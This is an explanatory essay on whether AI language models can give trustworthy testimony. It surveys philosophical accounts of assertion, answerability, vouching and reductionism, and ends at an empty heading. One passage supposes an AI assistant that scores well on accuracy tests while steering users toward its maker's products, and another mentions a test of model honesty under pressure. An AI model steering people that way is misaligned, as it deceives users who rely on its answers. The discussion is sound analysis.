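# What trustworthy AI testimony would require beyond accurate text

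## What does testimony offer that accurate text does not?

Testimony, as philosophers use the word, is telling someone that something is so and offering the telling as a reason to believe it. A friend who mentions last night's score gives testimony, and so does the author of a history textbook. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that people depend on testimony for most of what they know, since nobody has the time or the means to master every subject alone. A growing share of it now comes from large language models, AI systems that learn from very large collections of text to produce new text. The paper cites a 2025 estimate that AI had written all or part of about 9% of newly published US news articles.

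Many of the sentences that AI systems produce are true, but whether those sentences deserve the trust people give a good witness is a separate question. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) illustrates the difference with the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." In one case, a laboratory produces the sentence using a calibrated assay, a test that measures how much of a substance is present. The laboratory keeps logs and checks its instrument against known standards, and problems in later work with the sample could expose a mistake. In the other case, a language model working only from text produces the same sentence because numbers like that are typical of laboratory reports.

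If the sample does contain 3.2 mg, the laboratory's sentence and the model's are both true, and a reader who saw only the words could not tell them apart. But if the sample had contained 5 mg, the assay would have given a different figure, while the model would still have written 3.2. The laboratory has what Reynolds calls answerability, meaning that a mismatch between its sentence and the sample can affect what it reports, keeps or withdraws.

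### Telling, asserting and reporting

Philosophers have tried to define testimony more precisely, with mixed success. C. A. J. Coady's definition, one of several in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, has three conditions. The statement must be evidence for what it states, and the speaker must offer it as evidence; the speaker must have the competence or credentials to speak truly on the matter; and the statement must bear on an open question, for people who need evidence about it. Critics reply that a notoriously unreliable friend who says that humans spontaneously combust all the time has surely testified, even though the statement is not evidence of anything. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes two senses of testimony. A speaker testifies in the first sense by reasonably intending to convey information, and in the second whenever a hearer reasonably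 takes an act of communication as conveying it. The second sense covers cases where people learn from a speaker's words regardless of what the speaker intended.

Assertion is the act of putting a statement forward as true and taking responsibility for it. The commitment accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* emphasize the responsibility. C. S. Peirce held that people who assert something expose themselves to penalties if it proves false, unless they have a good excuse. John MacFarlane, building on Robert Brandom, holds that an asserter who is fairly challenged must give adequate grounds, refer the challenger to the person whose word they relied on, or withdraw the claim. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, adds that the speaker has to take on the commitment by explicitly presenting the proposition as true. Whether an AI system can do any of this is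 in dispute.

MacFarlane's option of referring the challenger to someone else fits much ordinary talk, because most testimony is relaying, which means passing on what others have already reported, with or without saying so. Original reporting is finding out something about the world that is not yet on the public record, by witnessing it, asking people, or obtaining and examining evidence. A journalist who obtains the laboratory's unpublished logs is doing original reporting, while a website that rewrites the resulting article is relaying. AI-run newsrooms, in operation since 2026, have raised the question of whether machines can do the journalist's part. Someone doing either kind of work may also verify a claim before passing it on, by checking it against evidence that could have shown it false. Ten websites that copied one article do not verify it, because they would agree even if the article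 were wrong.

### Accuracy, reliability, honesty and trustworthiness

Accuracy belongs to a single statement, and a statement has it when it matches the world. Both versions of the lead sentence pass.

A source's reliability is how often it gets things right. A good record is valuable, but it does not settle whether a hearer gains knowledge from a particular statement. Sanford Goldberg illustrates this with a story quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Wilma has known Fred for years as a highly reliable speaker, and Fred tells her that Barney has been at the stonecutters' conference all day. In one version, Fred knows this. In the other, he makes it up for reasons of his own, something he has never done before, and Barney happens to be there anyway. Fred says the same true sentence in both versions and has the same long record, but Goldberg argues that Wilma knows where Barney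 was only in the version where Fred knew it himself.

A source can also go wrong without bad intent. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) observe in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that a source can be right on average and still fail to recognise that a particular question lies outside its range.

Honesty is a property of speakers. An honest speaker does not say what they take to be false, and does not mislead about their grounds or their confidence. John Turri's experiments on assertion include a watch collector, Maria, who believes she owns a 1990 Rolex because her inventory mistakenly lists one. If Maria tells a guest she has the watch, her statement is false, but she is not lying. She knows that the inventory is sometimes wrong, however, so a fully honest answer would mention that she is relying on it. In Lackey's example, a creationist schoolteacher, Stella, teaches her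 pupils the biology textbook's account of human evolution, which she believes is false. Lackey argues that the pupils can still come to know it from her. Stella is dishonest by the definition above, though a parent might reasonably be glad that she teaches the textbook's account.

Accuracy and honesty are distinct in machines as well. A system can be right but overstate its certainty, as Karnatak and colleagues note, or produce a falsehood but properly flag it as unverified. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point for software engineers, that factual correctness alone cannot establish honesty. MASK, a test it discusses, therefore compares the beliefs researchers elicit from a model with what the model states under pressure. Talk of a model's "beliefs" is contentious, and Karnatak and colleagues avoid the issue by asking only whether a system's outputs function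 as if it had them.

Trustworthiness requires more than any of these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a trustworthy person is both competent and willing to do what others trust them to do. Annette Baier added that people who trust can be betrayed, whereas people who merely rely on something, such as an alarm clock, can only be disappointed. Katherine Hawley attributed the difference to commitment. In her example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work and someone else eats the leftovers. That person relies on the colleague but has no claim to lunch and no grounds for complaint if the colleague packs less one day. If the two had an understanding about eating together, the colleague would owe an apology.

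Some philosophers reject the distinction. On what Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, to trust someone is only to judge that the risk of relying on them is low, so a sufficiently reliable AI system would qualify without meeting any further condition. The disagreement matters for AI because reliability is the property that developers know best how to measure and improve. But even a reader who accepts a risk-assessment view needs a way to judge the risk of relying on a particular statement, and that risk depends on how the statement was produced.

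### How a language model comes to state a fact

Suppose the laboratory re-runs its assay this morning, finds that the instrument had drifted, and corrects its figure to 4.1 mg. If someone asks an AI system about the sample this afternoon, whether the answer can reflect the correction depends on which of several processes produced it.

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, until the predictions improve. The parameters come to store a great deal of information about the world. They don't change after training ends, so they can't reflect later events or corrections.

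The model does benefit from earlier corrections. Many of the people who wrote its training text had looked, measured, argued and corrected each other's mistakes before they wrote. The reliability that a model's output gets from their checking is its inherited support. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability, and requires that the people behind the text corrected it against the facts and that the effects survive in the model. A model trained mostly on propaganda would fail this condition. It would also inherit the effects of a long practice of correction, but the propagandists would have been correcting for audience response and the party line.

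Reynolds treats Othello-GPT, a model trained only on move sequences from the board game Othello, as the strongest case of inherited support. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, its moves changed. Reynolds explains that this result does not generalize far because the moves in Othello fully determine the position, whereas no amount of laboratory writing determines how much lead is in a particular vial. He expects inherited support to be good where text is plentiful, stable and repetitive, and poor for recent events, obscure sources, local observations and exact quantities. He also expects it to preserve the general patterns of a practice better than its particulars, so a model might discuss a field competently but invent the quotations and author lists.

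After the first training, developers train the model further on example dialogues and on ratings of its answers. This stage can lead a model to make statements that the original text hardly contained. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced the stock denial of consciousness that many models give when people ask about their inner lives. The denial was almost absent from the original text but common in the small, hand-picked set of example dialogues. Human ratings teach a model what raters approve of. Some of the raters' checking carries over if they looked things up, but the model also learns confidence if they preferred confident answers. The ratings cannot reflect anything that happened after they were collected.

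Automated checks teach facts better because they don't depend on anyone's approval. Developers can reward a model when its code passes a test or a proof checker accepts its proof, and the errors these checks find change the model. But the checks find only the errors they test for, and they stop when training ends. Reynolds compares this with a model that has learned arithmetic against a checker but still has no way to tell whether today's figure is right.

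Retrieval is the earliest point at which the 4.1 mg figure can reach the system. A system with retrieval searches the web or some other collection when the question arrives, and gives the model what it finds. This is a live route, meaning that a fact in the world can correct what the system says now. It works if somebody at the laboratory has written the correction down where the search can reach it. It fails if the index is out of date, or if the system retrieves only half of a record or a passage that is worded like the question but concerns another sample. In each of these failures, the system will still appear to have consulted a source.

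Tools and sensors can shorten the path. A system that queries the laboratory's database or takes readings from the assay could report 4.1 mg before the figure is published, provided it calls the right tool and uses the result. The kind of tool matters, since a camera can show the vial but can't measure the lead. A user who objects that the figure has changed may also get a corrected answer, but the next user will still get 3.2 mg unless the system saves the correction in a memory that later sessions load.

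### Meaningful words and fresh errors

Much of the philosophical argument about language models has concerned whether their words mean anything. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their messages without ever seeing either island. They argued that its replies have no connection to what the people are discussing. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen countered with Izzy, who grows up in a sensory-deprivation chamber with only a text screen. They argued that Izzy's words do refer to things outside the chamber. Reynolds takes neither side and argues that the octopus and Izzy have the same limitation whoever is right about meaning, because a fact that never enters the text they receive cannot change their replies.

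It follows that meaningful words do not by themselves bring the ability to detect fresh errors. Even a live route may not be enough. Reynolds reserves the term corrective control for a system, together with its tools and human checkers, that can both detect a new mismatch and repair it, and he lists five requirements:

- the relevant change in the world reaches the system;
- the system can register a mismatch against some standard;
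- the check does not merely repeat the error of the process that it checks;
- the mismatch is specific enough to guide a response;
- the system can improve the output in time.

A thermometer with a separately calibrated monitor that raises correct alerts meets the first four requirements, but it lacks corrective control if everyone ignores the alerts. Independence is probably the easiest requirement to overlook, since a second AI model that reviews the first may share its mistakes. Reynolds judges independence by how often the checker repeats the error when the first model is wrong.

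No experiment is needed to show that, once training is over, a later fact can reach the model only by a live route. Reynolds's predictions about which added route helps which task, however, have not been tested. He suggests a medical trial with two sets of questions, one answerable from guidelines and records and the other requiring a current measurement or observation of a patient. He expects retrieval to help mainly with the first set and a measuring tool with the second. If retrieval alone helped both sets about equally, that would count against his account. He concedes that a simpler theory, on which all that matters is whether the system has the relevant information, predicts the same result. To show that his account is better, it would have to predict the effects of new combinations of tools and tasks more accurately than the simpler theory does.

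Reynolds concludes that a text-trained model inherits what testimony has produced but lacks the standing of a testifier. The model falls short of the laboratory in three ways. First, the laboratory has access to the facts because its instrument responds to the sample, whereas a language model may have only what others wrote earlier. Second, a good laboratory honestly states how it measured and how far off the figure could be, while a model can produce the same confident sentence from a measurement, a web page or a habit of phrasing. Third, somebody at the laboratory is responsible for errors and has a duty to issue a correction when the figure turns out to be 4.1.

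## Can an AI system testify, or is it only an instrument?

In 1990 the philosopher Edward Craig distinguished informants, who tell people things, from sources of information, which people can learn things from without being told. A clock is a source of information, while a person can be either. A laboratory technician who puts on thick gloves before touching a vial is a source of information, because anyone watching can work out that its contents are dangerous. If she tells them "That one is toxic," she is an informant.

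People check instruments and informants differently. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) points out that people ask whether a thermometer is calibrated but not whether it is honest. With an informant, they also care about honesty, challenge what they hear, and accept retractions. Petruzella argues that most people now treat chatbots as informants. They dispute a chatbot's answers, treat "You're right, I was mistaken" as a real correction, and get annoyed when the answers are evasive. The evidence is informal, and the behaviour is partly a result of product design, since chatbots apologise and speak in the first person. The evidence shows how users behave, but they could be making a mistake, since people also shout at printers, which are only instruments.

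In a keynote talk, Schlangen (2025) presented the argument that assertion requires personhood and language models are not persons, so language models do not assert. He also presented the reverse argument, that if assertion requires personhood and language models do assert, they must be persons. A reader who finds both conclusions hard to believe can reject the shared premise that assertion requires personhood. It therefore matters why assertion is supposed to require a person.

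### Giving one's word

On Richard Moran's assurance view, telling someone something means giving them your word. A footprint in the mud is evidence that somebody passed, whatever that person intended. But a technician who tells a client that the water is safe to drink takes responsibility for its being true, and on Moran's view this gives the client a reason to believe her. If a language model cannot take responsibility for anything, it cannot give anyone that kind of reason, however often it is right.

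The assurance view explains why the client can complain if the water turns out to be unsafe, but it explains less well how the client comes to know that the water is safe. Suppose a cleaner overhears the conversation. The technician has not assured the cleaner of anything, yet the cleaner seems to have learned the same fact. Jennifer Lackey uses eavesdropping to argue that people can learn from testimony that was not meant for them. A defender of Moran can reply that the cleaner only has good evidence, which is not the same as being told. But then good evidence is enough for learning the fact, and learning facts is most of what people want from an AI system.

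Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach a stronger conclusion from Robert Brandom's account of assertion:

1. To assert something is to act, and whoever does it takes on responsibility for justifying the claim to others.
2. Machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert or testify.
4. So a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe anything unless some person accepts responsibility for it.

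Brandom illustrates the first premise with a two-year-old who walks into a room and confidently announces that the house is on fire. The child doesn't try to grab a favourite toy and run, so does not grasp what the announcement commits a speaker to. For the second premise, Sparrow and Flenady cite a near consensus in AI ethics. They themselves argue that responsibility makes sense only for beings that could feel remorse or suffer punishment, and that people recognise such feelings through faces, voices and bodies. They admit that this reason is controversial and invite readers to substitute another. The "testimony gap" is named after the responsibility gap, the worry that there may be nobody it is fair to blame when a learning machine does harm.

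Sparrow and Flenady compare AI systems to Brandom's parrot, which squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. Brandom grants that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as they could from a photocell. But a person who says the same words also commits themselves to what follows from them, for example that the thing is coloured and is not green. Sparrow and Flenady acknowledge that ChatGPT could already draw these consequences, at least some of the time, but reply that it cannot stop when a light turns red, or answer for it if it fails to stop. The first half of this reply is weak, since driverless cars, which they mention themselves, do stop at red lights, and the second half repeats premise 2.

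The parrot is also a problem for step 4. If the squawk supports the inference that something red is nearby, it is a reason for belief even though nobody has accepted responsibility for the parrot. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that anyone who has watched the parrot long enough to rely on it has accepted responsibility, as they hold about people who observe a machine. But then a lone user with good records can do all the vouching, and step 4 means only that people need grounds for relying on an instrument. The earlier steps still support the narrower conclusion that nobody can hold the machine itself to what it said.

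### Respect for the hearer

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, looks for the difference in the speaker's attitude to the hearer. The argument has six steps:

1. Cooperative speakers must have "discursive respect" for their hearers.
2. Today's language models cannot have it.
3. So they cannot speak cooperatively.
4. To assert, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that the best assertions do.
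5. Nobody can do that without being able to speak cooperatively.
6. So today's language models cannot assert.

Discursive respect is a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation, and to speak accordingly. Almotahari adapts it from Stephen Darwall's account of respect and Paul Grice's account of conversation as a cooperative activity. In one example, someone at a station asks a lost-looking stranger whether they need help. When the stranger says yes and starts to explain, the questioner says they were just curious and walks off. By asking, the questioner had taken on an obligation to hear the stranger out.

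Almotahari's defence of step 2 is unusual because it doesn't depend on looking inside the models. Almotahari argues that anyone who is shown respect in a joint undertaking owes it in return, so if language models had discursive respect for their users, the users would owe them the same. But a user who closes the browser tab halfway through an answer owes no apology, though they would owe one if they walked away from a friend in mid-sentence. Almotahari concludes that the models don't have discursive respect. The paper compares people who feel they should be polite to chatbots with gamers who feel uncomfortable about mistreating a virtual dog even though they know it isn't real.

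This inference is doubtful. Almotahari suggests that people owe each other respect in conversation because a snub can hurt them. A system might therefore weigh its user's goals carefully and still be owed nothing, because nothing could hurt it. Almotahari replies that a state which creates no obligation is not respect, or anything close enough to serve the same purpose. That protects step 2 but makes step 5 harder to accept, because the capacity to be hurt now has to play some part in passing on knowledge. A traveller who asks for a platform number needs the clerk to understand the question and answer it correctly, and it is hard to see what the clerk's capacity for hurt feelings adds.

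The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because Almotahari reserves "assertion" for one ideal way of passing on knowledge and allows that there are others. Very young children use a different one, and language models might too, in roughly the way that macaques inform each other through reliable calls. So someone who accepts all six steps of the argument could still learn the platform number from a machine.

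### What the hearer learns

Lackey argues that people learn from speakers' words, not their beliefs, so Stella, the creationist teacher, can pass on knowledge of evolution that she lacks. Her statements are reliable because she follows the textbook, and that reliability is enough for her pupils to learn from them.

If speakers can testify without believing what they say, a machine's lack of beliefs looks like less of an obstacle. Lackey does not draw this conclusion. She limits testimony to persons, among whom she includes some animals, because persons have intentions, desires and motives. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, relay Billy Wheeler's question to her: if testifiers need not believe what they say, why can't instruments testify? Lackey could reply that Stella still understands the textbook and chooses to teach it. But a substitute teacher who read the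 same chapter aloud without understanding it would probably inform the pupils just as well.

Freiman and Miller give the example of an airport employee who announces a gate change over a loudspeaker. The next day, a computer makes the same kind of announcement over the same loudspeaker. The employee's announcement is an assertion. The computer's has the same function and sounds the same to travellers, who learn from it for the same reason. Freiman and Miller conclude that it would be arbitrary to deny that the computer's announcement is some kind of assertion. Elizabeth Fricker calls such announcements "fake testimony", but even she agrees that travellers who discover that the voice is automatic still have their grounds for believing it.

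Almotahari denies that travellers learn from an employee and from a computer for the same reason, because only the employee passes on knowledge by cooperating with them. But Almotahari makes an exception for an employee who performs the task mindlessly. Many gate announcements must be made this way, and travellers do not seem to miss more flights as a result.

Sanford Goldberg has a different objection. A thermometer's makers may vouch for thermometers of that type, but nobody vouches for the particular reading of 38.2°C that a father gets when he checks his daughter for fever. Freiman and Miller answer with a story about a constable who asks a paperboy how his wife, Betty, is doing. The paperboy asks a woman hanging out laundry, who shouts to a neighbour, who shouts to Betty. The reply, "She's fine", comes back along the same route. If the constable objects that Betty was ill this morning,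 the paperboy can fairly say that he is only passing on what he heard. The people in the middle are responsible only for passing the message on accurately, but the constable still learns how his wife is.

This is a good model for much of what AI systems do, since they mostly relay what someone else found out. But the constable's chain leads back to Betty, who knows how she feels. When a language model produces a figure because figures like it are common, there may be no one at the start of the chain who knew the figure was right.

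Whether the speaker is an agent affects the hearer's knowledge only indirectly. A speaker's honesty matters because people can lie, and a sense of responsibility matters because it makes people check what they say. A loudspeaker connected to the airport's live flight data needs neither, since the data keep its announcements accurate. Without some such safeguard, serious errors can get through when no sensible person is involved. Freiman and Miller mention a driver whose card was charged 81 billion dollars for a tank of petrol, a figure that any cashier would have queried. Knowledge therefore requires a safeguard against error, which can be a careful speaker or something else, such as the airport's data connection. Blame is different because it requires someone the traveller can resent, and reliable data cannot provide that.

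### New names for what machines say

Several writers have tried to settle the question by proposing a new category. Freiman and Miller propose "quasi-testimony" for verbal output that is designed to resemble testimony and conforms to norms like those for human speakers. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, adds "technology-based beliefs", which have a non-human source, like beliefs from instruments, but are acquired through sentences, like beliefs from testimony. He also considers whether a chatbot's output might be the group testimony of everyone who wrote its training text. He rejects this idea because those people never intended to testify through the chatbot, and because it would draw attention away from the companies that built the system.

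*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) sets out conditions for "AI-testimony". The output must state or imply a proposition, an AI system must generate and deliver that output with no other human directly involved, and the hearer's experience must resemble that of hearing a person. Under these conditions, an announcement that software assembles from flight data can count as AI-testimony but a pre-recorded one cannot, which is odd because travellers have the same reasons to believe both.

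Freiman's definition of gaining knowledge from AI-testimony adds only that the proposition must be true, so it counts lucky guesses as knowledge. The text-only model that writes "3.2 mg" from learned text patterns produces a proposition with no human involved, and it reads like a chemist's. If the sample happens to contain 3.2 mg of lead, the reader meets every condition in the definition without knowing how much lead there is.

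Marsili suggests in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI* that machine utterances satisfy different accounts of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why people feel torn about whether those utterances are assertions. That seems right about the word "assertion", but it leaves open which of the features behind these accounts should matter to a user.

### A speaker one can question

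Users plainly care about being able to ask questions. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) argues that readers want contact with the thinking behind a text, and that there is no thinking behind machine-written text. A person who asserts something stakes some reputation on it. Others track how often that person is right and on which subjects, ask what they meant, and watch their views develop from one text to the next.

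Questioning also shows how many witnesses there are. In Benson-Tilsen's example, David thinks his community should shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, David has one witness, not two, and he needs to trace the claims back to find that out. Readers can't trace claims back when a text blends them, unsourced, into an apparent consensus.

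Some of these complaints are about abilities, and Benson-Tilsen dated them to 2025. He objected that no mind behind the text runs experiments, gathers new information or corrects itself. AI agents, which use tools and take many steps towards a goal, can do these things whether or not they have minds. An agent can search, run code, find that the result contradicts its draft, and rewrite the draft. If it had access to the right messages, it could look up where Carol and Bob got their stories. The objection still applies to text that a model produces in one pass with no way to check it.

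Follow-up questions are harder. A chatbot will nearly always answer "Why did you say that?", but it may make up the justification afterwards, as people also do. An agent that logs its searches gives the questioner a record to compare with its answer, which most human speakers can't offer.

Reputation applies to AI systems only in part. Outsiders can record how often a model is right about law or medicine, just as Benson-Tilsen wants readers to do for people, but the record covers only one version of the model, which the company may replace next month. The model also has nothing to lose by being wrong. Its record can still predict its accuracy on questions like those already recorded, as a barometer's can. Having nothing to lose matters more for new kinds of question, where a person with a name to protect would take extra care. With a machine, it is the developer who needs an incentive to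 take that care.

Benson-Tilsen argues that text a person generates with a language model and posts is not that person's testimony, even if language models turn out to have minds. He accepts that this objection weakens the more the person rewrites the text. The objection is to people presenting words as their own without having done the thinking, so better technology would not resolve it, and it would apply equally to someone who hired a ghostwriter and never read the result.

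### Whether somebody else can give the word

Sparrow and Flenady think that people vouch for machines all the time, which is why the testimony gap is easy to overlook. A person who vouches must be suitably qualified and able to tell whether the machine is working. They don't need to be able to explain fully how it works, since a long record of observation may be enough. If somebody disputes the output, "the machine said so" may excuse the person who vouched, but it doesn't justify the claim. Sparrow and Flenady add that the gap never closes permanently, because a community may later decide that it was wrong to rely on the machine. They also warn against holding people responsible for output they had no way to check.

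Goldberg's thermometer shows that vouching can mean two things. A developer can promise that its system answers questions of some type correctly, say, 95% of the time, without having seen the answer a particular user receives. A publisher who has checked a sentence can promise that this sentence is true. If the sentence is false, the publisher has broken that promise, but a developer can keep its promise even when the system gives some false answers. Users who mistake the developer's general promise for a promise about the answer they received will wrongly believe that someone has vouched for that answer.

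A company could also agree in advance to treat all of its system's output as the company's own statements, as an airline presumably does with its gate announcements. That would be a rash promise for a system that will answer questions on any subject.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* holds that either chatbots do not speak, and people are fundamentally wrong about their output, or the notion of responsibility needs to become broader. Vouching offers a third option, since a publisher can vouch for a machine's sentence without the machine being responsible for anything, but this works only if someone has accepted that role. If a chatbot's maker disclaims the accuracy of every answer, nobody has vouched for the answers, even if a court later makes the maker pay for them. Freiman acknowledges a related difficulty, that responsibility for an AI system's output is spread over many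 people and institutions, and leaves the question of how to distribute it to future work.

### Modelling AI systems as testifiers

Bell (2026), in the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, assumes that AI systems have no mental states and so are not testifiers, but argues that for many purposes philosophers can treat them as if they were, much as chemists use balls and sticks to stand in for atoms and bonds. He adapts three conditions for such models from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. The model and the thing it stands for must have similar observable features. In the model, those features must produce or ground the property of interest. And there must be no known difference that would break this connection in the real case.

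Suppose two AI systems disagree about a subject the user knows nothing about. Writers on human expertise, notably Alvin Goldman, recommend looking at experts' track records, their interests and biases, and whether other experts agree. Bell argues that this advice also applies to AI systems, because it concerns how likely a source is to be right and does not depend on the source having intentions.

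Agreement between language models is a problem here, because models that learned from much the same text may make the same mistakes. Bell's method can handle this because it lets the modeller adjust the human side of the comparison. For a medical system with a flat manner, he suggests imagining a nurse who lacks the usual emotional responses. For several similar language models, one could imagine ten experts who all studied under one teacher and never checked what they learned. Their agreement would add little to the word of any one of them.

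Bell's worked example comes from Amber Ross, who asks when people may defer to an AI system whose reasoning they cannot follow. She starts from John Hardwig's conditions for deferring to human experts, one of which is that the layperson has not done the reasoning. Bell shows that translating this condition directly to AI would let people defer whenever no human or transparent system had done the task, even if it would take only a minute. Ross's version asks whether any human or transparent system has done the task on the scale that the AI system will. When a first translation fails like this, Bell recommends going back to the human case to see what else makes deference reasonable there.

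He prefers this to inventing categories, because defining AI-testimony does not help anyone decide when to believe it. He also thinks such definitions can exclude interesting cases. For example, suppose a student generates several essays on the fall of the Soviet Union, picks one and submits it. Her professor realises that a machine wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. Because a human chose the essay, it may not count as AI-testimony under Freiman's conditions. The criticism is fair, and Freiman's definition also lacks a test of reliability.

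Bell's method cannot answer a question that depends on a difference between people and machines, such as sincerity, which he lists among the human properties with no AI counterpart.

### Calibration and sincerity

Car manufacturers design speedometers to show more than the true speed, for reasons of safety and liability. A driver who knows this can treat the speedometer as an instrument and subtract a little. Freiman and Miller also describe automated call-centre messages such as "your call is third in line", in which the number may be whatever the designers think will keep people from hanging up, so callers cannot correct it to find the length of the queue. Philip Nickel argues that a machine whose function is to report the truth produces insincere speech when its designers knowingly make it do otherwise for some other purpose.

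An instrument needs calibration, and its users can measure its errors and allow for them. A testifier must also be sincere, because a speaker with a motive can be accurate nearly everywhere and mislead people only when doing so benefits the speaker. An AI assistant could do well on every general test of accuracy and still steer people towards its maker's products when they ask what to buy. If the assistant is only an instrument, this is a small fault on one kind of question. But if the maker arranged the steering, the maker has misled its customers. The maker can owe them sincerity even if the assistant cannot, and good average accuracy does not meet that obligation.

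## What entitles a hearer to believe a speaker, and does it extend to AI?

A visitor to a foreign city asks a stranger where her hotel is. He says it is three blocks down the road, and she believes him. Most people would call this reasonable, even though she knows nothing about his honesty or his sense of direction. Philosophers disagree about what makes it reasonable, and their answers affect whether it would also be reasonable for her to believe a chatbot.

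Reductionists hold that hearers need evidence that a speaker is reliable, such as a track record, and that this evidence can't just be somebody else's say-so. Anti-reductionists hold that hearers may believe a speaker by default, unless they have a reason for doubt, which philosophers call a defeater. The visitor would have a defeater if she noticed that the stranger was holding his map upside down.

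### Hume and the experience of witnesses

David Hume gave reductionism its classic form in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He saw no necessary connection between what people say and what is true. He argued that people believe witnesses only because they have found that the facts usually match the reports. Experience has also shown them that this is because most people have decent memories, prefer to tell the truth, and feel ashamed when caught in a lie. Hume thought that nobody would have any confidence in testimony without these discoveries.

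A chatbot presumably feels no shame, but on Hume's view a hearer could still be entitled to believe it. We know from experience that people feel shame, and we could learn from experience that a machine is accurate for other reasons.

Hume also thought trust should vary with the kind of report. He was suspicious of witnesses who contradict each other, have a stake in the matter, hesitate, or insist too strongly. And he wanted better testimony for an unusual event than for an ordinary one. His example is an Indian prince who had never seen frost and refused to believe the first accounts of it. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly, although the accounts were true.

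How much a hearer should trust a chatbot's confirmation can depend heavily on how likely the claim was to be true in the first place. Suppose people ask a chatbot about 10,000 rumours, and it confirms 95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. If half of the rumours are true, it confirms 4,750 true rumours and 250 false ones, so 95% of its confirmations are right. If only one rumour in a hundred is true, it confirms 95 true rumours and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its confirmations are right. The chatbot sorts rumours equally well in both cases, but someone who hears it confirm an unlikely rumour should be far more doubtful than its 95% accuracy suggests.

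### Whether anyone has checked enough

Hume's global reductionism holds that hearers need evidence that testimony in general is reliable. To get it, they would have to compare a great many reports with the facts, and C. A. J. Coady argued that nobody has done this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this checking is circular. To check what Alice says, a hearer may have to ask Bill, and to check Bill they may have to ask Carly, and so on until they come back to Alice or run out of people. Checking also takes time, and hardly anyone has confirmed for themselves more than a tiny part of what they believe about history, medicine or biology.

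Elizabeth Fricker objected that testimony is too varied to have one general level of reliability. Friends, for example, are usually right about which music they like but often wrong about politics. She defended local reductionism, which requires the hearer to have evidence only that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. If a friend says he has a new puppy, the hearer may remember visiting him after he said this before and finding a puppy each time. Fricker also wanted hearers to monitor speakers for signs that they are insincere or don't know what they are talking about.

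Local reductionism has difficulties of its own. Three-year-olds have not lived long enough to check their parents' record, yet they seem to learn from what their parents tell them. The visitor looking for her hotel also has no record for the stranger she asks. Kenyon replies that she can use other information about the situation, which might include the fact that people seldom gain by misdirecting tourists. Some research in social psychology raises a harder problem by suggesting that people are bad at spotting false testimony, though other researchers dispute the evidence. If people are bad at it, the monitoring that Fricker recommends will often fail.

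AI makes part of Coady's objection easier to answer. Testers routinely put a thousand questions to an AI system and mark the answers, which nobody can do with a neighbour. However, their answer keys come from reference books, official records and news reports. These are all testimony, as is the web page where most people read the results. A measured track record therefore lets readers base their trust in a machine on their trust in the people who tested it, but it doesn't give them the first-hand evidence that Hume wanted. That seems good enough for anyone who already relies on reference books, provided that the testers asked the right questions.

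### A track record that fits the question

Suppose testers mark 1,000 answers from an AI system. The system is right in 99% of the 900 answers about settled facts, such as the boiling point of ethanol, and in 59% of the 100 answers about breaking news.

| Kind of question | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled facts | 900 | 891 | 9 |
| Breaking news | 100 | 59 | 41 |
| All questions | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |

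The company could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, but a user who asks about this morning's earthquake should expect a correct answer only about 59% of the time. Breaking news makes up a tenth of the questions but 41 of the 50 mistakes. The 95% also depends on the mix of questions the testers happened to choose. With equal numbers of each kind, the same system would have scored 79%.

The testers also know least about the questions that cause the most trouble. With only 100 answers on breaking news, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, compared with less than one point for settled facts. Splitting the news questions into elections, disasters and sport would bring the record closer to what a particular user wants to know, but would leave even fewer answers in each group. And the testers can't mark an answer about breaking news until the facts have settled, by which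 time the company may have replaced the model.

Users have to know whether they are asking about a settled fact or about something that may have changed recently. Even a question about the amount of lead in a sample, which looks like a settled fact, requires up-to-date information if the laboratory corrected its figure this morning.

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, calls chatbots moving targets because developers may adjust them even between major updates. If a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, outsiders can't tell whether it has improved in general or the company has fixed only that answer. A chatbot's past record still has some value, since a company's next model may well share the weaknesses of its last one. But companies often replace their models within months, so a user who relies on last year's record must guess how much has changed.

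Users can't do much of Fricker's monitoring either. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to learn a subject and its language together. Harry Collins and Robert Evans call command of the language interactional expertise, and distinguish it from the contributory expertise of people who can do the work. Magnus argues that chatbots break the usual link between the two, since they can write like experts on subjects they get wrong. Hesitation, one of Hume's warning signs, is little help if training has taught a model to sound confident about everything. A local reductionist's main reason to believe a chatbot is therefore its measured record, which has to cover the current version and the kind of question being asked.

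### Reid's two principles

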